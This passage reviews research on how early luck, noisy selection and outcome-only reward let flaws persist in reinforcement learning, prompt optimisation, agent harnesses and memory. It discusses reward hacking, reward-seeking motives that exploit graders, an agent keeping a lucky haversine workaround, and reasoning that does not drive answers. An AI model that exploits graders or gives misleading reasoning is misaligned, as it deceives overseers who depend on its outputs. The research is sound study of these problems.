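The research group Geodesic studied this feedback in a toy model of reinforcement learning with three actions. Two of them earn the same reward, and the third earns less. During training, whichever of the two better actions starts out more common comes to dominate, even though the other earns just as much.

This happens because the update rule changes each action's log-weight in proportion to its share of attempts times its reward minus the average reward. Suppose action A starts with 30% of attempts, B with 20% and C with 50%, and the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.5, so A's log-weight initially grows at a rate of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and B's at 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. By the time C has dropped to about 5% of attempts, A has 69% and B has 26%. A's share has gone from 1.5 times B's to more than 2.5 times B's, even though both actions receive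 the same reward.

This result depends on how the algorithm takes its steps. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures* notes that another version, natural gradient ascent, gives the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory. Under that equation a trait grows in proportion to its share, so two equally rewarded actions keep their original ratio, and A and B would end up with about 57% and 38%. Geodesic likewise lists the choice of mathematical form as an open question, and says that toy models like these don't prove that the same effects occur in language models.

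Small batches add luck even when the two good actions start out equal. Suppose A and B each make up 10% of attempts. In a batch of eight, there is a 53% chance that exactly one of them appears, and then it gets all the positive credit. In a batch of 80, the chance is about one in 2,300. In Geodesic's simulations, too, runs that start from the same even split end up favoring different actions, and they vary less with large batches and a low learning rate.

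The same feedback can preserve a lower-reward action for a while. Geodesic gives the model a faithful way of doing a task, which works 80% of the time, and a hack that always earns the reward. If the hack starts out rare enough, the model learns the faithful method first, then switches to the hack with further training. In this toy model, with updates computed exactly instead of from samples, the action with the highest reward always wins eventually, even if it is an exploit. A lucky mistake that earns less reward than the proper method would therefore lose out, but that could take longer than any developer trains a model.

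Sampling can also miss the proper method entirely. If that method has shrunk to 1% of attempts, 92% of batches of eight won't contain it, and those batches provide no direct evidence that it works better. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that exploration determines which behaviors and motivations the reward function evaluates. Denrell's learners had the same problem because they stopped testing the options they had underestimated.

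Geodesic also considers differences that don't affect the reward. A model could complete a task because it wants to help the user or because it wants a high reward. If both motives produce the same actions in training, they receive the same reward, and the initial mixture determines which one takes over. Training records from the two cases would look identical, but the models could behave very differently in a new situation. Geodesic cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues that produced similar dynamics in language models deliberately built to contain such a mixture. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work in a real model, but not how often it arises when nobody builds in the mixture.

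### Which traits training favors

Some AI safety researchers apply this reasoning to a model's motivations and call it the behavioral selection model. A cognitive pattern, meaning an internal process that influences what an AI does, gains influence if the behavior it produces leads to high reward. Its final influence also depends on how likely the pattern was at the start, which earlier training affects. On this view, a motive the developers didn't intend can survive as long as it goes along with reward wherever they train the model.

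*Physics of RL*, an essay on the model, discusses what happens when training includes more kinds of tasks. A lucky mistake that works on one task should do badly, since it will fail on the others. But the essay is mainly about reward-seeking, a habit of reasoning about what the grader wants and acting on it, which could be useful on almost any task with a grader. In the essay's toy model, an attempt either uses such reasoning or relies on skills specific to the task. The outcome depends on how much more reward one approach earns at first, how quickly each improves with practice, and how well each transfers between tasks.

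In simulations, adding tasks made reward-seeking more likely to win, even when it was very rare at first. This result assumes that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as task-specific skills. By the essay's own account, several other assumptions are unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task without reward-seeking does nothing to improve the reward-seeking approach. Varied training might also strengthen harmless general abilities such as arithmetic. Still, variety seems a much better remedy for lucky mistakes than for exploits, because a general tendency to exploit graders may benefit from it.

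Researchers have begun to replace such arguments with measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, verified the framework across several reinforcement-learning setups and models. They hope such measurements will give researchers common ground for testing the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject.

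The remedy depends on which pressure is at work. In the word-problem example, the developer could break the association by showing the model more solutions that check the answer without rounding. That would not fix a trait that earns reward by fooling the grader, because there the developer has to change the grader. Counting how often each trait appears would not distinguish the two cases.

### When nobody measures the incumbent again

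Luck can also become permanent when people do the selecting. Suppose the incumbent has a true quality of 70 but scored 74 on its test, and the developers keep 74 as the score to beat. A challenger has a true quality of 72, and its measured score has a standard deviation of 2 points. It will beat the incumbent's score only about 16% of the time, because it needs more than 2 points of good luck.

If the developers test the incumbent again on fresh items, with the same size of error, its expected score is 70. The challenger's lead then averages 2 points, with a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8, so the challenger wins 76% of the time.

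If the developers compared such challengers with the stored score of 74, they would reject about five for every one they accepted. The accepted ones would also have been lucky, scoring about 75 on average when their true score is 72. If the developers store that score too, the next challenger, with a true score of 73, has only a 15% chance of beating it. So the system improves, but each new incumbent's inflated score protects it from better challengers.

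If the incumbent was lucky because the test happened to contain questions that suit it, a slightly revised version will probably share some of that luck. A revision with a true quality of 71 that inherits all 4 points of luck would score 75 on average and, with the same 2-point error, beat the stored score 69% of the time. The unrelated challenger is truly better but would beat the stored score only 16% of the time. Reusing a test may therefore favor tweaks to the current system over new designs, even when the tweaks leave its flaws in place.

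Retesting the incumbent does not always improve results, however. A harmful change that lowers true quality to 68 has about a 0.1% chance of beating the stored 74 but a 24% chance of beating a freshly measured incumbent. If nine proposals in ten are harmful in this way and the tenth raises quality to 72, accepting whatever scores higher on a fresh comparison loses 0.28 points per proposal on average. Comparing proposals with the lucky stored score instead gains 0.03 points, because almost none of them beat it.

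The better solution is to measure both candidates more accurately. With four times as many items, the error in each score falls to 1 point, and developers making a fresh comparison would accept the good challenger 92% of the time and the harmful one 8% of the time. If nine in ten proposals are harmful, they would still only break about even or slightly improve on average, so they should also require a larger gain before accepting a proposal.

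### When a flaw should disappear, and when it should last

Random mistakes by a grader do not necessarily preserve a flaw. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes training with unreliable graders under GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a policy-gradient method that also rescales the credits within each group of attempts. In the simplest case, every attempt is either good or bad. If p is the share of bad attempts, it changes at the rate

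−η[p(1 − p)]² (f_good − f_bad),

where f_good and f_bad are the average credits of good and bad attempts. As long as good attempts earn more on average, the bad ones decline, however often the grader errs in individual cases.

Bad attempts may decline very slowly, though. The factor [p(1 − p)]² is largest when half of the attempts are bad and about 640 times smaller when 1% are, so for the same difference in credit, the last traces of a flaw take a long time to remove. The formula is symmetrical, so progress is just as slow when 99% of attempts are bad, and a flaw that has almost completely taken over can persist for a long time even though the reward now favors the alternative.

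The most direct prediction of these models is that a flaw should keep spreading only if attempts that contain it receive at least as much reward, on average across the actual mix of training questions, as attempts that don't. Developers can test this by comparing the two groups. If the flawed attempts receive less reward and the flaw still spreads, imperfect transmission or the effects of training on other tasks would be more likely explanations.

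As with the pigeons, habits that differ from run to run suggest luck. Another test is to increase the batch size, which should make the runs more alike if early luck entrenched the flaw, but won't help if an association in the starting model is responsible. In that case, developers could try adding examples in which the useful habit appears without the flawed one.

A flaw may also last because the model has almost stopped trying the alternative. If so, a modest number of good examples of the alternative should be enough to start a recovery, since the reward already favors that method. If the model then tries both methods often and still returns to the flawed one, a lack of exploration was not why the flaw lasted.

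Developers can check for lock-in by retesting an incumbent and its rejected challengers on fresh items. If luck kept the incumbent in place, its score should fall, and more of the challengers should beat it than did the first time. If its score holds up, its earlier victories were probably deserved.

Geodesic proposes a clean experiment to test whether habits that have no effect on reward persist through reinforcement learning. Researchers would first teach a model such a habit, like calling bugs in code "goblins", and vary how often it appears in the training examples. They would then run reinforcement learning on coding tasks and count how often the model still uses the word.

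## Experiments on choosing checkpoints, settings and edits

The claim that scores are overstated is the easiest of the three to test, and many experiments measure the overstatement. Fewer measure wrong choices, and very few follow a system long enough to see whether a wrong choice lasts.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang collected some evidence on choosing checkpoints, settings and edits. In their loops, a model starts from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." Then a model, usually the same one, receives the instruction and four questions that the first model got wrong, and writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop runs for 20 rounds with the same selection set.

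The tasks were sorting questions into 50 categories (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving math problems (GSM8K). The main study used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

In an earlier, exploratory study, the model saw wrong answers from the selection set, so enlarging the set gave the model more varied examples to learn from as well as making the test more accurate. Hu and Tang fixed this flaw in the main study by taking the examples from a separate pool. They also drew 600 fresh held-out items, wrote down their hypotheses in advance and ran every condition with eight seeds. The table shows the results, in percentage points, for loops that accepted any rewrite with a higher score.

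| Task and model size | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Inflation fell sharply in all four settings, although on Banking77 the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The held-out gains were less consistent. On TREC, the larger selection set led to better instructions in seven of eight seeds for the small model and in all eight for the larger one. On GSM8K, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The model probably proposed few substantial improvements for a more accurate test to select, since no condition gained more than 3.1 points.

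Hu and Tang expected a decline on Banking77. In the exploratory study, loops with 16 items had ended 5.4 points below their starting instruction, as if harmful changes were accumulating, but that result came from three seeds and was not statistically significant. In the main study, the average loss was only 0.6 points, and only four of the eight seeds lost anything. The loops' selection-set scores rose by 12.5 points, wrongly indicating substantial progress.

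The mathematics of harmful loops predicts a steady decline only if the loop keeps accepting changes. These eight loops accepted only 12 rewrites in 160 rounds, so they couldn't get much worse, however misleading their scores were.

### Better starting points and published optimizers

A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve. When Hu and Tang gave the newer Qwen3.5-4B the same task, the first round gained about as much as the whole run. They then restarted the loop from a competent instruction, taken from the end of one of the model's earlier runs. They also tested two published prompt optimizers, programs that search for better instructions. GEPA has a model analyze failures and write new instructions, which it adds to a pool. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of instructions and searches among them. Both return the instruction that scores best on a validation set, which serves as their selection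 set.

| Method and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted loop, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Restarted loop, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

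With 16 items, the restarted loops had reported gains of 12 to 15 points but held-out gains of about zero. Only 5% of the rewrites on TREC improved on their incumbent, so most of the apparent progress had to be luck. The differences in held-out gain between 16 and 256 items are less certain, because Hu and Tang added the last four of the eight seeds after seeing the first four, and they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory.

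GEPA's scores were the most misleading, but its instructions were no worse with the small set than with the large one. Both versions were limited to 2,250 graded answers, which allowed a pool of 91 candidates with 16 items per test but only nine with 256. The wider search seems to have made up for the cruder measurement. MIPROv2 gives a cleaner comparison because it chose from almost exactly the same instructions in both conditions. On TREC, the larger set roughly doubled MIPROv2's held-out gain and did better in all five seeds, but it used sixteen times as many graded answers.

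These figures concern the scores GEPA uses internally to choose a winner. Its published results come from separate test sets, so the figures don't discredit them.

### Searching over models and settings

Zhang and Zhao's search program, Orcetra, spends about a minute per dataset trying types of model and hyperparameters. It used the test data to choose among them, which the two established tools it was compared with, FLAML and AutoGluon, did not do. With that advantage, it appeared to beat both, scoring highest on 57.1% of 513 datasets.

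After correcting the comparison, Zhang and Zhao reran 143 of the datasets. Orcetra's share of wins on them fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, statistically level with its rivals. Selection explains only part of that drop. When they scored the same searches with and without choosing on the test data, on 104 datasets, choosing on the test data raised the share of wins only from 32.7% to 37.5%.

Most of the remaining drop came from unequal computing time. Orcetra had checked the clock only between candidates, and so ran for a median of 120 seconds despite a nominal limit of 60. That advantage is more like an exploit than a lucky result.

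Choosing on the test data inflated the reported accuracy by only 0.27 points on average, even with eighty candidates, probably because the candidates shared most of their errors. On a typical test set of 6,000 rows, the gap in measured accuracy between two equally good models with 75% accuracy would have a standard error of 0.79 points if their errors were independent, but only 0.22 points if the models disagreed on 3% of rows.

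An average bias of 0.27 points is too small for most users to notice, but it could still change which tool ranks first. On the original classification tasks, Orcetra's median lead over the better of its two rivals was only 0.10 points.

### How far scores move between checkpoints and seeds

Neighboring checkpoints usually differ little in true quality, so changes in their scores roughly measure the noise. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested language models with 1 billion parameters on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. The scores of the last 30 checkpoints spanned 1.7 percentage points. If all 30 were equally good and their scores spread evenly around the average, the highest score would overstate its checkpoint's quality by about 0.85 points, enough to mislead a developer looking for a gain of half a point.

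They also trained ten models that differed only in their random starting values, and ten that differed only in the order of the training data. If a benchmark's scores varied a lot between these models, they also tended to vary a lot between the late checkpoints of a single run. A developer can therefore use late checkpoints to estimate which benchmarks are noisiest, without training ten models.

Scores on small math exams are much noisier. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested nine models with 20 seeds each. The seeds changed only the randomness in the models' answers, not the models themselves. Scores on the 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, a math competition, still varied by as much as 15 points, with each question worth 3.3 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its score by up to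 8 points.

Many reported improvements were no larger than this. The three Open-RS models, for example, were made by further training a small DeepSeek model with reinforcement learning. Their developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several math tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on the 2024 AIME, the starting model scored 28.7% and the Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. DeepScaleR, another model built from the same start, still showed an improvement, averaging 37.0%.

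The starting model's scores had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across runs. If a developer tested ten equally good checkpoints once each on this exam, the best score would overstate that checkpoint's expected score by about 7.4 points, nearly as much as DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3. But Hochlehnert and colleagues did not measure how the original developers chose their checkpoints, and differences in prompts, answer-length limits and software can also produce gains that fail to replicate.

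An average of ten runs still depends on which questions the exam contained. The model LIMR scored 30.7% on the 2024 exam, up from its base model's 20.7%, but on the 2025 exam it scored 7.8% and the base model 8.7%. DeepScaleR gained about 8 points on both exams. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting, meaning that a model adapted to particular questions instead of getting better at math. The adaptation could have come from the training data as well as from choosing checkpoints on the 2024 exam.

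### Agents that edit the software around them

An AI agent's harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around its model. Developers have begun to let models improve the harness automatically. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined one such method on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent performs by typing commands. A model reviews earlier attempts and edits the harness, and after five rounds the method keeps the version that solved the most tasks.

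When the harness was improved and tested on the same tasks, average success across three models rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. The tasks were then split into 45 for editing the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for a final test. On those 34, average success was 63.2% both before and after the edits, and the individual models' success rates changed by between −1.4 and +1.2 points.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the edits were shortcuts for particular tasks. That may be right, but the original gain may have been noise, since two measurements of GPT-5.4 mini with the unedited harness, 59.4% and 56.9%, differed by more than the average improvement. A test of 34 tasks could also easily miss a real gain of a few points.

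A much simpler use of the same budget worked better. When the agent made five separate attempts at each task and submitted one that passed the task's automatic checks, it succeeded 82.0% of the time. This is also selection on realized success, but it selects an answer that has already solved the task, not a harness that must work on other tasks. If the checks are sound, it doesn't matter whether luck helped produce that answer.

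The results were very different on long games. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of games whose rules the agent must discover by playing. Letting the agent revise its harness for each game raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. In one game, the tools and notes that GPT-5.6 Terra wrote for itself helped raise its score from 11.8 to 100. Wang and colleagues compared the best scores reached during play, which favors luck, but they did so for both the fixed and the editable harness. Luck is unlikely to explain such large differences. These games left the agents a lot of room to improve and gave them detailed feedback, so useful edits were easier to find and recognize.

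### How often the winner was the wrong choice

In the main study by Hu and Tang, the loops with 16 selection items accepted 69 rewrites across the four settings. Of these, 19 lowered held-out accuracy, 13 of them by at least 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out measurement. With 256 items, the loops accepted 150 rewrites, of which 49 lowered accuracy, 17 of them by at least 1.8 points. The larger set reduced the share of accepted rewrites that caused a drop of this size from 19% to 11%.

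The task mattered at least as much. With 16 items, four of the 41 accepted rewrites on TREC were clearly harmful, compared with nine of the 28 on Banking77 and GSM8K. Selection with a crude test works tolerably well if good candidates are common, but when they are rare, many of the winners are mistakes.

A test with only 16 items can also miss good candidates, because several instructions often get exactly the same score. In three of the ten MIPROv2 runs with 16 items, six to nine candidates tied for first place and the program kept the earliest, which was the original instruction.

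Heineman and colleagues measured errors in a more expensive decision, the choice of training data for a large model. Developers often make this choice by training a small model on each of several datasets and using the dataset that produced the best one. For pairs drawn from 25 datasets, Heineman and colleagues checked how often the better dataset for small models was also the better one for larger models.

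On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scores from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two training datasets would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model 89% of the time. On Minerva MATH, they did so 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Models that small solve very few of the problems, so counting right answers gives almost no information about which dataset is better. Measuring how much probability the models gave to the correct answers instead raised the Minerva MATH figure to 90%. Some of the remaining errors probably matter little, since two datasets that are hard to rank may be almost equally good.

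The ratio of the spread between models to the noise predicted how often a benchmark would rank the datasets correctly, as expected from the selection model. Neither the spread nor the noise predicted this on its own.

The results also suggest that adding questions can make rankings less accurate if those questions don't distinguish the candidates. Ranking datasets by sixteen of MMLU's subjects was 2.6 points more accurate than ranking them by the whole test. Heineman and colleagues may have settled on sixteen after seeing the results, so that gain could be partly luck too.

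Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints also helped. It raised the share of correct rankings from 68.9% to 71.3% across 30 benchmarks combined, but on 16 individual knowledge benchmarks the change ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 1.6.

### Whether wrong choices last

In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 selection items, the incumbent's inflation grew over time. Measured relative to the starting instruction's inflation, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 in the last ten. Later winners seem to have faced a higher threshold, as lock-in would predict. Their measured gains overstated their held-out gains by 5.2 points on average, whereas the selection model predicts 9.7 points for a comparison on fresh items.

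In runs with 256 selection items, Hu and Tang also scored every rejected rewrite on the held-out set, which helps show whether the incumbents kept out better candidates. In the last ten rounds, only 1.7% of candidates beat the incumbent on the selection set, while 16% beat it on the held-out set. This gap is weak evidence of lock-in because most of the held-out leads were too small to trust. Only 2.3% of candidates led by more than 1.8 points, so there were few clear improvements to miss.

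Their small exploratory test with a new selection set every round suggests that any lock-in from reusing the same items may have helped. On TREC with 64 items, the loops with new sets accepted 33 rewrites, 39% of them harmful, and ended with a gain of 14.4 points. The loops that reused the same items accepted 16 rewrites, 25% of them harmful, and gained 21.3 points, though the runs also differed in other ways.

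Agents that write notes for themselves provide a more direct example of a lucky mistake that lasts. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a long series of website tasks. After each task, the agent writes down what it learned and consults these notes on later tasks. One method, Agent Workflow Memory, saves procedures only from successful attempts, while another, ReasoningBank, also draws lessons from failures.

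Some tasks required finding the distance between two places, and the map website sometimes failed to load. The agent then used the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the surface of a sphere and ignores roads. Occasionally the estimate happened to be close enough for the grader to accept it. ReasoningBank saved this workaround as a lesson, and the agent began using it on other map tasks.

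The trick entered the notes at different points in different runs, apparently by chance. The earlier it entered, the more often the agent retrieved it afterward. The agent also kept advising itself, across many kinds of tasks, to use programming interfaces it couldn't access. A general tendency in the model seems to explain this second bad lesson better than an accidental success does.

Ye and colleagues counted how often the agent retrieved the haversine notes, but this count does not show how many answers the notes made wrong. The wider results are consistent with early accidents shaping what follows. In 17 of 24 comparisons, scores varied more between runs when the agent had memory than when it did not. On 180 tasks involving the software site GitLab, the gap between the best and worst of three runs grew from 4.4 to 7.8 points when the agent used ReasoningBank. Three runs give only a rough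 estimate of variation, so the individual comparisons are uncertain.

Task order had a clearer effect. The usual order starts with easy tasks, on which an agent's early lessons are more likely to be sound. In that order, ReasoningBank raised average success on WebArena's 812 tasks from 54.8% to 56.3%, but the gain was not statistically significant. In one shuffled order, it lowered success to 49.8%.

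Ye and colleagues then gave the note-writing model more information, including the grading criteria, error messages from the website and a warning not to recommend actions that the agent couldn't perform. In the same shuffled order, success rose to 52.7%, still below the agent's rate without notes.

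## Experiments on reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome

The web agent that estimated road distances with the haversine formula kept its mistake in a notes file that anyone could have deleted, but reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Researchers disagree about how much rewarding only the outcome strengthens bad reasoning. Some find that trained models reach many of their right answers through nonsensical reasoning, while others find that training on answers alone makes the reasoning sounder.

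### Right answers from wrong solutions

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on about 9,000 math problems with outcome reward. They then collected four solutions to each of 170 problems from four math benchmarks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of ways in which bad reasoning had reached a right answer, and four doctoral students read the solutions and revised the list. They ended up with six types:

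| Type | What goes wrong | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Uses an invalid method that happens to give the right number | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests a few cases and claims that the rule always holds | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Jumps from a confused derivation to the right answer | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes, for example, that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
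| Irrelevant errors | Makes a mistake that doesn't affect the answer | 15 |

Their example of a numerical coincidence is striking out the 6s in 16/64.

These flaws aren't equally serious. A student who forgets to rule out x = 0 loses a mark, but the method still works on most similar problems. A right answer that depends on a numerical coincidence is a lucky mistake in the full sense. In one solution, the model had to undo six rounds of a process that reflected a point in the x-axis, moved it up 2 units and reflected it in the y-axis. The model counted each of these three steps as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds. Its answer was still right because two rounds return every point to where it started, and so do six. If each round had moved the point further up, the same confusion would have given a wrong answer.

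Miracle steps may come more from memory than from luck. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. They suspect that many of these problems were in the model's original training data and that it had memorized the answers, though they acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational. A memorized answer is rewarded every time the same question comes up, so it works like an exploit on a fixed set of training questions but doesn't help with new ones.

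### Counting only the sound solutions

Researchers often give a model many attempts at each question. Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N attempts is right. To estimate it, they collect G attempts, count the c right ones, and calculate

Pass@N = 1 − (G − c choose N) / (G choose N),

where the fraction is the chance that N attempts drawn from the G are all wrong. Verified Pass@N counts an attempt only if its reasoning is sound too. The difference can be large. If a model gets a question right in 1% of its attempts, its Pass@100 is 63%. If only a tenth of those right answers have sound reasoning, its verified Pass@100 is less than 10%.

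On the 2024 AIME, the outcome-trained model's standard score kept rising as the number of attempts grew, but its verified score leveled off at around 64 attempts and was only 26.7% at 1,024. Mang and colleagues put the gap between the two scores at 31.2 percentage points. They doubt that guessing explains much of the gap, because an AIME answer can be any of a thousand integers. But a program that picked integers from 0 to 999 at random would find the right answer within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time, so standard scores with that many attempts are poor evidence of reasoning.

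The verified scores are probably somewhat too low, because Gemini judged the reasoning and sometimes rejected sound solutions. People checked its judgments of 859 solutions with right answers. Gemini rejected 295 of the 304 they considered flawed, but also 93 of the 555 they considered sound.

### What changed when the reward covered the reasoning

Mang and colleagues then replaced the outcome reward with a process reward. Gemini wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem, and a second small model learned to apply it. The rest of the training stayed the same. Verified Pass@1024 rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and the gap between the standard and verified scores narrowed to 21.3 points. Solutions with miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and those with neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113.

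Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, probably because the model wrote longer solutions with more places to slip. The overall share of flawed solutions changed less than these counts did. Among the right answers that people checked, 38% of those from the outcome-trained model and 33% of those from the rubric-trained model had flawed reasoning. The rubric-trained model got more questions right and its mistakes were less serious, but its reasoning was still far from reliable.

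Some of the gain may also have come from Gemini's knowledge of math, which the rubrics carried into the training. A fair test would have had Gemini score the solutions without a rubric, but Mang and colleagues judged that too expensive. They also didn't measure how often the model made these mistakes before any reinforcement learning, so their experiment shows that outcome reward leaves a lot of bad reasoning in place but doesn't show that it creates any.

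### Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after training. They asked whether a model uses its written reasoning and whether a reader could work out the answer from it.

The researchers call their first measure the causal importance of reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token, make the model answer immediately, and compare the probability it gives its eventual answer with the probability it gives that answer after the full reasoning. The score is the average difference, measured with a standard formula for the distance between probability distributions. If the model had settled on its answer before it started reasoning, the score is close to zero.

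Their other measure is the sufficiency of reasoning. They delete every mention of the answer from the reasoning and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out from what remains, once with the original question and once without it. If both attempts give the same answer, the reasoning counts as sufficient.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzle, from geometry to Sudoku, using 20,000 examples of each and rewarding only the answer. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 of the 40, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. A Llama model of similar size ended up solving one logic puzzle with only the words "reasoning process here" as its reasoning, which it copied from the template in its instructions.

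The most likely explanation for the low scores is that the model didn't need to reason. Yu and colleagues trained more copies of the model to answer directly. On the puzzles where both scores had ended up below 0.15, the copies trained to reason were on average 5 points less accurate than the ones that answered directly. On the other puzzles, they were 18 points more accurate. So the low scores mostly reflect reasoning that didn't help produce the answer but was rewarded because a right answer happened to follow it. Such reasoning does less direct damage than a wrong method, but it will mislead anyone who reads it to find out how the model works.

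Outcome reward worked much better on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. Causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. But causal importance and sufficiency don't measure whether the reasoning is correct. In the example that Yu and colleagues print from the trained model, the question asks for the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|. The region is a square with an area of 4.5. The model instead describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which has the same area. Changing the 3 to another number wouldn't expose the mistake, because the square and the triangle would still have equal areas.

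Yu and colleagues found two remedies. On eight puzzles where both scores were near zero, they first trained the model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, with the final answers left out. After 64 such examples and the usual reinforcement learning, causal importance reached about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Even two examples helped. The second remedy was to add either score to the reward, which raised both scores without lowering accuracy. It didn't reliably help on puzzles the model almost never solved, since the extra reward contains no information about how to solve them.

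### Why sound reasoning usually earns more

The best argument on the other side is that correct reasoning succeeds more often than incorrect reasoning, so rewarding success favors it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned this into a theorem about GRPO. Let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that incorrect reasoning does. With many attempts per question, the average credits are

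- for correct reasoning, (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- for incorrect reasoning, −p(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is larger than β, training should make correct reasoning more common, even if it starts out rare.

The theorem's condition can fail on particular questions. In the earlier policy-gradient calculation for 16/64, α was 0.5 for dividing and β was 1 for striking digits, so the signs reverse and training favors striking digits. Wen and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions and suggest that human feedback or examples from other models may be needed to correct them.

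They tested their claim on DAPO-Qwen-32B, a model made from Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning on math answers. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) recounts a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that had cast doubt on this kind of training: with hundreds of attempts per question, the original model solves more problems than the trained one. The paper itself finds that training mostly helps models finish in time and get answers right more consistently, and that they rarely learn to solve problems they couldn't solve before.

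Wen and colleagues suspected that the original model's late successes were often flukes, so they used a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which is the same as verified Pass@N. CoT stands for "chain of thought", the model's written reasoning. On the standard measure, the original model again caught up with the trained one on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead up to 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was clearest on the 2025 exam, which came out after the original model's training data had been collected.

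On easier benchmarks the difference was small, and on Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the trained model did no better. The judge was also a fairly small model, though Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. It may treat brief solutions as incomplete, which would count against a model that hasn't learned to write out its steps. Mang and colleagues had the same trouble with OpenAI's o4-mini, whose terse answers were hard even for people to assess.

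### How both results can be true

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and tracked how the reasoning changed. The share of right answers with correct reasoning started rising almost at once and kept rising. But after 180 steps, when the model was getting nearly all of the easier training questions right, a substantial fraction of its solutions to them still contained flawed reasoning. Training can thus improve the reasoning and still leave many mistakes, which is compatible with what Mang and colleagues found.

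The formulas show why progress slows on easy questions. Suppose half of the attempts reason correctly and always succeed, and the other half reason incorrectly but succeed 95% of the time. Then 82% of groups of eight attempts contain only right answers. Every attempt in such a group gets the same reward, so none is reinforced or discouraged. Training on harder questions, where incorrect reasoning usually fails, would discourage it more strongly.

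Yu and colleagues' results fit the same explanation. If a model can answer a puzzle without reasoning, good and bad reasoning succeed about equally often, and the reward favors neither. On the hard MATH problems, the model needed its reasoning, and the reasoning improved. Both sets of findings can hold only if the tasks differ in how much more often sound reasoning succeeds than bad reasoning. Remembered answers and multiple-choice questions shrink that advantage by letting bad reasoning succeed more often.

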